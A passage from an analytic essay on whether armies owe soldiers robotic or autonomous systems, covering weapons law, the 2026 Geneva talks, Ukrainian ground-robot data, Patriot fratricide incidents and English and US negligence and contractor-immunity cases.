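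Gross acknowledges that a duty to use accurate weapons might lead states to stop buying them. It is also unclear whether an army must give up an attack when the enemy jams its drones, or whether it must use up its best weapons first. Even a helicopter's unguided cannon may be more accurate than a laser-guided missile in a street full of dust and glass. Gross is unsure whether the duty covers only using a drone or also buying or developing one, and he recommends working out its limits case by case.

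His factual premise is also less secure than his legal reasoning. Even analysts using public reports disagreed about how many civilians American drones killed in Pakistan. For 2008, Gross cites both the New America Foundation, a think tank, which counted 28 civilian deaths, and the analysts Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann, who estimated 175. Without better figures, a commander cannot know which weapon minimises civilian harm.

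Even if Gross is right, the duty is owed to civilians, so a dead soldier's relatives could not sue for its breach. It also does not cover a supply run, which is not an attack. The duty could still help the relatives indirectly. If the army was already required to use a remotely operated robot to protect the people in the farmhouse, it could hardly argue that using one to protect the soldier was unreasonable.

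The Danish researcher Frederik Rosén makes a narrower argument that is easier to accept. He argues that an army with surveillance drones must use them before attacking with any weapon. *Lifting the fog of war*, published by the Danish Institute for International Studies, sets out his position and compares the drone to binoculars that a gunner has to pick up before firing. Article 57 already requires attackers to do everything feasible to check their targets, so Rosén only has to show that a drone makes more checking feasible.

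He explains that commanders have traditionally weighed precautions against the time they take, the danger to soldiers and the danger to equipment. A drone that arrives early and can stay overhead removes most of the first two concerns, often leaving only the danger to equipment. Risk to a $100,000 drone is a much weaker excuse for skipping a precaution than risk to a $3 billion bomber.

An army that sends robots to protect its soldiers owes civilians more care than before, because more precautions become feasible when no soldier is in danger. Infantry entering the farmhouse may have to shoot quickly because they could die if they wait. A robot can wait, move closer or let an enemy shoot first, and the army risks only a machine. Protecting soldiers can therefore help civilians, but only if the army uses the added safety to be more careful. If it merely sends robots into more farmhouses, the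 civilians may end up worse off.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, gives a reason to expect machines to improve on soldiers. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and controls anger, when they should compare them with real soldiers. According to psychological research, real soldiers are tired and afraid, see threats that they expect to see, and may want revenge.

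That correction is fair, but it does not show that any existing machine does better. Mistakes also vary between soldiers, whereas a software fault may be present in every robot that runs the software. One frightened soldier may fire on a farmer carrying a spade when another would not, but a fleet of robots that classifies spades as rifles will make the same mistake everywhere until somebody notices.

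### Life and dignity

Some opponents would still object to autonomous weapons even if the machines made fewer mistakes. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, called for states to suspend development of "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on a framework. He accepted that such machines might in some respects behave better than soldiers, since they would not act from panic or revenge. But he thought it might be wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill a person, and that if so, no degree of technical competence could justify it.

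In his later work he based this on the rights to life and dignity. He argued that killing is arbitrary unless a human being has deliberated about it, and that a machine that processes people as data treats them as less than human. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar position. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds says that letting an algorithm determine such decisions crosses a moral red line, and denies that better technology could fix the problem.

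If Heyns is right, a state cannot owe its soldiers a fully autonomous weapon, however many of their lives it would save. One serious objection is that armies already kill people without anyone deliberating about them individually, for instance by firing artillery at a map reference. Heyns's defenders can answer that a human still decided to fire on that place at that time. Another serious objection is that a soldier who dies for lack of a safer weapon also has a right to life, and it is not obvious why the way an enemy fighter is killed should matter more than whether the soldier lives.

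Accepting Heyns's view may lead to relatively few additional deaths among soldiers, though, because it rules out machines that use force without meaningful human control but not remotely operated ones. In the farmhouse example, remotely operated robots save 15 of the 20 soldiers, so five would die under his view. More would die if jamming made remote control unreliable, which is already a problem in Ukraine.

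Human Rights Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), extends the objection to policing. Force in peacetime must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the organisation doubts that a machine could judge any of these. It wants a treaty. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, took a more cautious position in General Comment 36 (2018). It said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless they have established that using them conforms with the right to life. The comment does not bind courts, and it could allow a weapon that meets this test, but it places the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. A soldier's family asking for such a weapon would in effect depend on the ministry having already met that burden.

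### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon may be lawful against tanks in open country but unlawful in a town, so a reviewer can approve it for only the first use. The treaty does not specify how to carry out the review or require a state to publish it.

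The review sets a minimum standard and does not assess whether a weapon protects the soldiers who use it or whether a better one exists. Gross points out that the law on weapons consists mostly of prohibitions, which is one reason a duty to adopt a weapon fits it badly. Ulgen considers how the review relates to the care a ministry owes its troops before deployment, but that is a question of liability.

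In a claim by a soldier's family, the review mainly affects the date by which the ministry should have deployed an armed robot. The ministry could not have been careless for failing to deploy the robot before its lawyers had time to approve it. The time needed for review would be a reasonable defence for some months, but only if the review had begun. If the manufacturer changes how the robot recognises targets, the lawyers may have to start again, because approval of the old version is little evidence that the new one is lawful.

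States may also give up a weapon that protects their own forces. Anti-personnel mines protect soldiers cheaply, but they maim civilians for decades. Most states banned them in the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which Simpson and Müller cite as proof that states can agree to renounce a military technology. In 2025, however, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty. These governments accepted more danger to civilians when they thought the danger to their own forces and people had grown.

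### Geneva, November 2026

No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons, and states did not agree in 2026 to negotiate one. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 5 September the members agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was meant to prepare for a review conference in Geneva in November.

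Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia held up the agenda on the first day. The United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed during the last night of talks. Løvold supports a treaty and criticises both governments. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft committed states only to negotiate "an instrument", without settling whether it would bind them. Russia still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions"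 had been removed.

Government experts have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia contends that the existing law of armed conflict already covers these weapons. Most participating governments replied that its drafters had not designed it for automated targeting. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

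Supporters of a treaty may negotiate it in another forum, as they did for landmines. The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and 163 states supported a resolution there, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A treaty made without the United States and Russia would not bind them, though it could bind Britain if Britain joined.

No treaty on autonomous weapons currently prohibits their use, so a ministry cannot cite one to a soldier's family as the reason it did not use such a weapon. It can more plausibly argue that it was sensible not to equip the army with weapons that states might restrict within a few years. This is a respectable reason to delay buying autonomous weapons, but it does not apply to remotely operated ones, because the dispute in Geneva is about machines that select and attack targets without human intervention.

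### Machines without weapons

Most of the limits in weapons law do not apply to unarmed machines, which are the ones a duty to personnel would usually concern. The talks in Geneva do not cover them, and neither does Heyns's argument. An unarmed truck normally needs no Article 36 review. The proportionality rule applies only to attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary, so it does not cover a supply run.

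The remaining rule, also in Article 57, requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including movements that are not attacks. It matters in the earlier example of the supply road, where an army that sent drivers on all 200 runs a year lost four drivers every two years. With robots it still lost one, because the enemy destroyed 50 robots a year and drivers had to make those 50 runs. If each loss means an explosion on the road, using robots leads to far more explosions. Suppose that one in 100 kills a resident of a village along the way. Over two years, the robots would then save three drivers, but one villager would be killed.

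An army that ignored this danger to villagers would be transferring risk to them, even though the robots carry no weapons. Planners can usually avoid the problem easily by sending the robots around the village or running them when people are indoors. A driver might have refused a longer, rougher route because it meant more time exposed to drones, but a robot can take it without putting anyone on board at risk. The duty to protect drivers would then come with a condition about routes, and the villagers' safety would rarely be a reason to keep sending drivers.

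Bomb disposal involves a similar trade-off. A robot that sets off a device in a street keeps the operator safe but may destroy homes that an operator working by hand might have saved. The robot should clearly go first when the police have time to evacuate the street, but if people are trapped nearby, the operator's safety alone no longer determines whether to use it.

An unarmed machine can also quickly become a weapon. In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. Police attached explosives to a remotely operated bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and killed him. The police chief said that other options would have put officers in grave danger. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

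The robot used in Dallas was not autonomous, since officers steered it and chose to detonate the charge. But they justified using it by the safety of their own personnel, which is also the reason for sending a robot to a suspicious package. A court that recognised a duty to deploy unarmed machines would have to decide whether the duty covers such improvised uses. The court would be wise to exclude them, because an army or police force that straps explosives or a machine gun to a cargo robot has made a new weapon, to which all the rules on attacks apply.

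## Whether autonomous systems make personnel safer

Every argument for a duty depends on the machine lowering the risk to the people it replaces. The robots' 75 per cent success rate in the negligence example was assumed, and no army appears to have published a measured one. The available evidence is a very large count of missions from Ukraine, a few experiments, many officers' estimates, and much better data from driverless cars, which do a different job.

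### Ukraine's mission count

Ukrainian units log their ground-robot missions in Delta, the army's battlefield-management software. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026), they recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026, 25,143 in August, and about 112,000 in the year to early September. No other army is likely to have as much experience using robots for work that kills soldiers. But the ministry does not report how many robots were lost, how many missions failed, or how many soldiers were killed or wounded doing the same job in vehicles or on foot.

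The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) describes each mission as lives "potentially saved". Estimating how many lives were saved requires knowing how many missions replaced a journey by a person and how often such journeys are fatal. If all 112,000 missions replaced one and 1 journey in 100 was fatal, the robots saved 1,120 people. If only half did and 1 journey in 1,000 was fatal, they saved 56. Nobody has published the figures needed to choose between these guesses.

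Tonnage can likewise overstate how many trips robots spare soldiers. The Third Army Corps told reporters in June that its robots had carried out more than 18,000 missions in a year, moved 4,500 tons of cargo and evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers, according to The Lowdown Blog's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps Ran 18,000 Ground Robot Missions, Inc 600 Wounded Evacs* (2026). The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* equates 200 tonnes of cargo with 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each. At that rate, the corps's robots replaced about 225,000 walks to the front, but no commander would have ordered that many. Without the robots, pickups or aerial drones would have carried much of the cargo, and some of it would never have arrived.

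The count may also underrepresent failed missions. Units earn points for sorties that a separate system has verified as complete, and Bidochko explains that they can exchange the points for equipment. They therefore have less reason to report a failed sortie, such as one in which the robot got stuck in a crater.

The evidence on assaults is much thinner. The Lowy Institute reports that one robot with a machine gun held a position for about 45 days, which presumably spared the soldiers who would otherwise have held it. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, Russian Telegram channels in November 2026 described an attack by 28 armed robots near Lyman and claimed that Russian forces had repelled it. A court could not derive a casualty rate from either report.

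### The 30 per cent figure

Writers on Ukraine's robots often cite a 30 per cent reduction in casualties, a figure that comes from a simulation by a Ukrainian military research institute. Charter 97's *The Ukrainian forces are using robotized military equipment at the front* (October 2024) relayed the result from another outlet, which got it from a source in the General Staff. The article gives three incompatible versions of the result: losses fell almost threefold, by almost a third, and to 30 per cent. For a unit that would otherwise lose 100 soldiers, these mean roughly 35, 70 and 30 losses. The article adds that fighting at the front had confirmed the result, but provides no data.

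Later writers disagree about whether the reduction has happened. In 112.ua's *Let robots perish, not people*, a General Staff official projects that robots "can help reduce" losses by 30 per cent. Bidochko attributes the figure to a model, which estimated a reduction of up to 30 per cent in the units that robots support. In the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, however, Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician, writes that the General Staff reports robots "have reduced" casualties by up to 30 per cent. A claimant who relied on the figure would need the simulation's assumptions about the enemy, the terrain and the robots, which the institute does not appear to have published.

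### How often the robots fail

Accounts of robots' reliability vary widely. The Lowy Institute cites an officer who said that robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions. In CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*, a company commander recalls guiding a robot carrying a casualty 1.7 kilometres in two and a half hours while its satellite link kept dropping. He thought that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail. Another unit, however, told the Lowy Institute that it had used one robot for 18 sorties in a month.

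The earlier Ukrainian estimate that robots on active parts of the front survive three or four missions more plausibly describes the worst sectors than the whole front. Robots carried out about 86,000 supply and evacuation missions from January to July 2026. If each robot had lasted three or four missions, Ukraine would have lost between 21,500 and 29,000 in those seven months. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces have carried out over 66,000 missions using ground robotic systems* (2026) reports that the ministry had contracted more than 22,000 robots that year by the end of July, and not all of those would have arrived. Ukraine also had robots left from 2025, so losses on that scale are not impossible.

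Ukraine publishes more about the Russian robots it hits than about its own losses. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counted over 500 hits in August (*More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones*, 2026). By late November the claimed total for the year had passed 4,000, but Vivdych notes that the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 was only 3,213 (*Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, 2026). Neither count can be turned into a loss rate because nobody outside the Russian army knows how many missions its robots attempted. Ukraine also claims that these losses are forcing Russia to put troops and armour back into supply runs. If so, robots protect drivers only as long as the army can replace the robots it loses.

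Two rescues come closest to a comparison on the same task. CEPA reports that a drone killed the driver of an armoured vehicle sent to collect a wounded soldier, and that six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the wounded man. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive. Losing six robots is better than one death and six injuries, but people retell such stories because they are extraordinary, so they are a poor guide to the average rescue.

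### A Finnish experiment

The most careful study of evacuation robots, *Feasibility of evacuation from the front line using unmanned ground vehicles* (Halme, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), used computer simulation. Its 470 participants, mostly Finnish conscripts, fought 44 skirmishes in which a platoon defended itself against a mechanised company. In each skirmish, three evacuation robots waited close behind the defenders. The attackers destroyed or damaged 70 of the 132 robots (53 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 44 to 62 per cent).

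The researchers report that 81 per cent of evacuation attempts succeeded, based on 22 successes and five failures. This excludes seven attempts that were still under way when time ran out. They also say that participants initiated 46 evacuations, which leaves 12 unaccounted for. If those 12 and the seven unfinished attempts all failed, the success rate was 48 per cent. The true rate is probably between the two.

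The experiment cannot show that robots are safer than stretcher teams, because the paper omits the wider study's two control scenarios without robots. Soldiers still had to drag each casualty to the robot under fire, and the researchers warn against inferring that robots improve survival. The result does suggest that armies should expect to lose about half of such robots in an intense attack, even though many of them hardly move.

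The experiment also provides no evidence about autonomy, because an officer was secretly steering the robot in the half of the scenarios where participants believed it was autonomous. One officer ran all three robots, and the administrators could revive that officer's simulated soldier after the enemy killed him.

### The people around the machine

Someone has to take a robot to its starting point, watch over it and sometimes fetch it back. In the CEPA report, a soldier drives the robots forward in a van, hides under trees when enemy drones appear, and carries a shotgun to shoot at them. His unit has fitted one robot with a hook to tow broken-down ones home, which spares soldiers a trip. Robots cannot get through some forests, so troops carry supplies by hand for the last stretch. RAND notes that remote operation does not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs.

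Armies have used robots for bomb disposal for decades, with similar problems. Rivero drove a robot every day in Afghanistan in 2013. On one mission he spent nearly forty minutes inching it down a ravine towards a suspected bomb, because none of its four cameras showed clearly what was under its tracks, while the rest of the team and its guards sat exposed. His team's missions failed most often because the robot lost its link, and the team leader then had to disarm the bomb by hand. The robot therefore moved some of the risk from the team leader to the guards. That was probably still worthwhile, since standing guard is much less dangerous than kneeling over a bomb, but a count of dead bomb-disposal officers would not include harm to the guards.

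Mine hunting at sea has caused too few casualties to compare the safety of crewed and uncrewed methods. A traditional minehunter takes about 40 sailors into or near a minefield. The uncrewed boats that the Royal Navy is adopting can search the minefield with sonar while their operators stay outside it. Western navies have rarely lost a minehunter since two American minesweepers sank off Wonsan, Korea, on one day in October 1950. The case for the boats therefore rests on avoiding a rare loss that could kill dozens of people. Launching and recovering the boats, which happens on every mission, is also dangerous in a swell.

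### Cars, trucks and tanks

The best numbers on autonomy come from driverless taxis. Researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, examined 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by the end of January 2025. The rate of injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at junctions was 96 per cent lower than for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. In a separate analysis of 25.3 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars led to two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. By September 2025, at 127 million miles, Waymo put the reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death at 91 per cent.

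Waymo staff wrote or co-wrote these studies, and they had to estimate how many minor crashes human drivers never report. The cars also operate in cities that the company has mapped in detail. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American drivers kill about 1.1 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was lower.

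A Waymo car still carries a passenger, so its safety gain comes from how well the software drives, while a cargo robot's comes mostly from having no one on board. Waymo's record shows that autonomy can improve on human driving in ordinary traffic and that researchers can measure the improvement fairly, but not that an autonomous truck would survive a drone attack.

Evidence from mines is weaker. China's mines have 4,000 autonomous trucks, but that number doesn't measure accidents. Rio Tinto has said that its autonomous trucks in Western Australia have caused no injuries since it introduced them in 2008, but it is hard to say how much of an improvement that is without knowing how many injuries crewed trucks would have caused on the same roads. Autonomous trucks also share roads with people, and at another operation in the state in 2014, one turned across the path of a crewed water cart and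 injured its driver.

It takes less evidence to show that robots make tank inspection safer. In the United States, 1,030 workers died in incidents involving confined spaces between 2011 and 2018, many of them from hazards such as toxic gas, lack of oxygen or engulfment. These hazards cannot hurt a worker who stays outside, and no enemy is trying to stop the robot. Workers still have to open the tank and lower the robot in, but an employer hardly needs a statistical trial to know this is safer than climbing inside.

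In nuclear plants, inspectors can calculate in advance how much radiation exposure a robot would spare workers. Radiation workers in Britain may normally receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year. Where the dose rate is 2 millisieverts an hour, a worker reaches that limit after ten hours. A robot that does 30 hours of inspection there saves 60 millisieverts, less whatever workers receive while placing, retrieving and cleaning it. If a robot gets stuck, the plant may have to leave it, as the operator of Fukushima did in 2017 with a probe inside a damaged reactor. Losing the robot costs money but exposes nobody to radiation unless someone goes in to retrieve it.

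### Patriot, 2003

Autonomous systems can also kill the people they are supposed to protect. The American Patriot air-defence system, which can select and engage targets without a person approving each one, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White in his F/A-18. Between the two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery and damaged the radar.

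A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were too broad, the battery lacked some of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft, and its link to the wider air-defence network was not working. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed too. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they thought was self-defence.

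The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It also found that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one per 20,000. An error that rare would be unlikely to appear in a test of a few hundred flights.

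The Patriot air defense system may have saved more soldiers than it killed, since a single ballistic missile can hit a crowded barracks. In 1991 one killed 28 Americans in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a software fault stopped a Patriot battery from tracking it. But the airmen Patriot killed in 2003 were also on its own side, and their families would not accept that the system had made everyone safer on average. A court asked to require an armed autonomous system for one group of soldiers would have to consider how it would affect the others.

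Patriot's software followed rules its engineers had written. Newer systems learn from data, which makes their errors harder to predict. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that a system's performance can fall sharply outside the conditions it was trained in. It gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A good record in Ukrainian fields would therefore be weak evidence that the same software would perform well in Iraq.

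### Distance or autonomy

Suppose, using invented figures, that an army has to deliver 100 loads along a road, and a crewed run kills the driver once in 100 times. The army can send robots instead, but whenever a robot fails, a driver has to go. Each remotely operated run also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody in the launch crew dies. Autonomous robots halve that risk because the crew can stay further back. Where communications are good, remotely operated robots complete 75 per cent of their runs and autonomous ones 85 per cent. Where communications are jammed, they complete 20 and 70 per cent.

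| Expected deaths per 100 loads | Drivers only | Remotely operated robots | Autonomous robots | Share of the total gain that remote control already gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good communications | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 81% |
| Jammed road | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 15% |

On the road with good communications, remote control provides most of the safety benefit, and autonomy adds a modest improvement that would be difficult to prove. Autonomy provides nearly all of the benefit on the jammed road. Both conditions occur in Ukraine. Bidochko reports that since mid-2026 Russia has fielded jammers against the satellite link that many robots use.

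But the assumption that autonomous robots complete 70 per cent of jammed runs is generous. Bidochko cites the head of the manufacturer Ark Robotics, who estimates that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles, while an operator makes the important decisions.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, points out that autonomy is most valuable when communications fail, which is also when nobody can correct the machine's mistakes. This objection is serious for armed systems but much weaker for cargo robots. A cargo robot may get lost or drive into a ditch when its link fails, but under remote control it would probably have been stranded anyway. The main exception is when villagers are on the road, because the robot could injure them.

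For a driver's family, a duty to remove people from the danger by any reasonable means therefore makes more sense than a duty to deploy autonomous systems. Autonomy would then matter only if the family could show that remote control did not work on that road and that an autonomous robot did.

### More runs, more risk

Robots can reduce the risk of each run but leave total deaths unchanged if the army makes enough extra runs. In the example, remotely operated robots with good communications reduce expected deaths to 0.35 per 100 loads, so the expected total would return to its previous level only if the army delivered nearly three times as many loads. On the jammed road, an 11 per cent increase in loads would be enough.

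Extra robot runs add risk for drivers only if people have to replace the robots that fail, though launch crews face some risk even if the commander writes off the failures. Extra deliveries may also save lives at the front, because a platoon with more batteries and building materials can defend itself better.

The Ukrainian data do not show whether ground robots are replacing drivers. Robot missions increased 3.3-fold between January and August 2026. Bidochko also reports that the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. That works out to about 64 supply and evacuation missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the growth in those months came from more units using robots. Nobody has published how many crewed runs the same units made before and after they received robots. If crewed runs fell as robot runs rose, the robots were replacing drivers.

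### What a court would need

A judge would need evidence comparing robots and personnel on the same task. Commanders tend to send robots where they would not send people, which makes robots look less reliable than they would be on an ordinary road. Commanders may also keep robots for short, familiar routes, which makes them look more reliable. Waymo's researchers dealt with a similar problem by matching roads and cities. An army could match runs by road, distance, time of day and the number of enemy drones overhead.

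The evidence would also have to give risk as a rate, and the choice of unit affects the comparison. The robot that made 18 sorties in a month moved for 88.5 hours, or almost five hours a sortie, while a pickup might be on the road for half an hour. If the launch crew faced a risk of 0.02 per cent an hour and the driver 2 per cent, the driver's risk would be 100 times as high per hour but only about ten times as high per load. Risk per load is the fairer measure because the army has to deliver loads. It should cover everyone the run exposes, including the soldiers who launch the robot and the driver who goes when it fails.

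Forty robot runs without a death are weak evidence that the robot is safer than a crewed vehicle. If a crewed run kills the driver once in 100 times, 40 crewed runs would still have a 67 per cent chance of passing without a death. At that level of risk, the chance of seeing no deaths falls to 5 per cent only after about 300 runs. A civil court does not require that much confidence because it decides on the balance of probabilities, and it can also hear evidence about why an empty cab is safer. Ukraine's 112,000 missions would be more than enough data if its army had recorded the casualties among robot crews and drivers on comparable runs.

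Finally, the robot must have been available when the soldier died. Ukrainian industry delivered 2,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to Rivero, so a death in early 2024 would raise very different questions from one in late 2026. Delivery alone is not enough. In Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, a Ukrainian battalion commander says that most brigades have no working specialist robot unit, and soldiers say that many units received their first robots with little idea how to use them. A claimant would have to show that a working vehicle, a trained operator and a usable link were within reach of that road, or that the army was at fault for not having them there.

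Evidence from Ukraine would not settle whether autonomous systems make a British force overseas safer. Bidochko notes that an expeditionary army has to bring its own spare parts, repair teams and communications. Ukrainian brigades have workshops close to the front and can draw on more than 200 domestic manufacturers. Unless its own trials had shown otherwise, the ministry could fairly argue that a robot that works for a brigade near Kharkiv might have been useless to a British company thousands of miles from the nearest replacement track.

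## Who is liable when a machine does the dangerous work

An army that replaces drivers with robots changes who gets hurt. On the supply road in the earlier examples, robots cut the deaths over two years from four drivers to one driver and one villager. The drivers had an employer with a duty of care towards them and a compensation scheme for their families, while the villager had neither and so was in a much weaker legal position. The soldiers who load the machines and the mechanics who repair them are also at risk.

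When the army replaces a driver with an autonomous robot, people also make the decisions that cause harm further in advance. A driver who sees a shape on the road at dusk has about a second to decide whether to brake. For the robot, an engineer has already chosen how sure the software must be that a shape is a person before it stops the vehicle. If that threshold is too low, the robot halts for every sack on the road and the drones find it, but if it is too high, the robot may run over a child. The engineer, the tester who decided whether to try the robot at dusk, and the official who accepted the results and bought it all had months to decide.

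### Choices made at a desk

The majority in *Smith* refused to extend combat immunity to equipment decisions that officials had time to think through. Ulgen, an international lawyer, asks whether, by the same reasoning, a government could be sued in negligence for its decisions to develop, test and buy autonomous weapons. Ulgen also asks whether the government, manufacturers and telecommunications companies might owe a duty of care to civilians injured by a badly tested weapon. Telecommunications companies are relevant because a machine may behave differently when its link fails.

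*Smith* concerned the ministry's own personnel, so it supports only part of this. A soldier hurt by a robot that the ministry never tested at dusk could rely on it directly. A villager could not, but may not need to, because English law is much readier to impose liability for injuring someone than for failing to protect them. The Supreme Court applied that distinction to the police in *Robinson* (2018). The dead driver's family complains that the ministry failed to send a robot, whereas the villager's complaint that the ministry sent one and it ran somebody over is a more ordinary negligence claim.

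Ulgen also considers whether soldiers and civilians could use domestic courts to enforce the weapons review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. That would be difficult in England, where judges do not enforce a treaty unless Parliament has made it part of domestic law. A claimant could more plausibly use the review as evidence. If the ministry's lawyers approved an armed robot for open country and a commander used it in a town, the approval would show what the ministry thought was safe. But the ministry may keep the review secret.

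Ulgen argues in a later paper, *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*, that an on/off switch does not give a human adequate control over a weapon. People have to exercise real judgment before and during deployment, and those involved beforehand include legal advisers, designers, programmers, manufacturers and private contractors. Involving so many people gives an injured person more potential defendants but makes it harder to prove which of them caused the injury. An engineer can say the tester should have caught the fault, and the tester can say an official knew the trials were incomplete.

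### When the machine acts in battle

No court appears to have decided whether combat immunity covers what an autonomous machine does in battle, so the answer has to be inferred from cases about people.

The ministry argues that forces operating against the enemy owe no duty of care under the rule in *Shaw Savill*, the case about the two darkened ships. It also argues that a robot a commander sends forward under fire is part of the operation, however the robot chooses its route.

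The American case *Koohi v. United States* (1992) supports this view. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship used the computerised Aegis air-defence system, and relatives of the dead sued both the government and the companies that had helped to build the system. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government was immune because the law bars claims arising from combatant activities in time of war. The immunity applied whether the missiles were "smart" or dumb, and whether or not the crew had been careless.

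The Ninth Circuit's reasons apply less well to an autonomous machine than its conclusion does. The court reasoned first that Congress did not want fear of liability to make troops hesitate in combat. Second, war has countless innocent victims, so it would make little sense to compensate only those hurt through negligence. Third, few Americans would want to punish service members for what they did to save their own lives. But a robot does not hesitate for fear of a lawsuit, and awarding damages over its software would not punish a sailor. Only the second reason still fully applies. The court also assumed that a person had given the order or fired the weapon, so a government would have to argue that the commander who switched the machine on counts as that person.

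An English judge would probably separate the commander's decision from the engineer's. The order to send the robot down that road under fire would be immune. A claim about how the engineer set the software, or about the lack of trials at dusk, could survive, as the tank claims in *Smith* did even though the shooting happened during an offensive. Lord Mance's objection to *Smith* would still apply, because the judge might have to examine the battle to find out whether the software or the commander caused the death. The robot's logs might make this easier, since they can record what its sensors detected and what the software did next much more exactly than a soldier can remember a firefight. But the logs may be secret, or the explosion may have destroyed them.

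The inference is weakest if engineers change the software between missions at a base near the front, which raises the same uncertainty as the jammer part in *Smith*.

### The escape hatch

Suing the maker instead avoids some of these difficulties, but the maker may answer that it built what the government ordered. The leading US case on that defence is the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the crash but drowned inside. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

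The court ruled by five votes to four that contractors can have a defence in such cases. Under state law, a maker is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The maker warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Justice Scalia explained that choosing a military design often means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that this choice belongs to the government. If juries could penalise makers for the government's choice, makers would raise their prices and the government would pay. The US Supreme Court declined to base the makers' defence on *Feres*, the rule that stops American soldiers from suing their government, because doing so would have protected makers too broadly when soldiers were hurt and not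 at all when civilians were. The defence therefore depends on what the government decided about the design, whoever the victim is.

In two of Scalia's examples, the maker would normally not be protected from liability. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outwards, the government has made no real decision about the hatches. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can meet the contract and still add a safety feature that state law requires.

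### The bomber at Bagram

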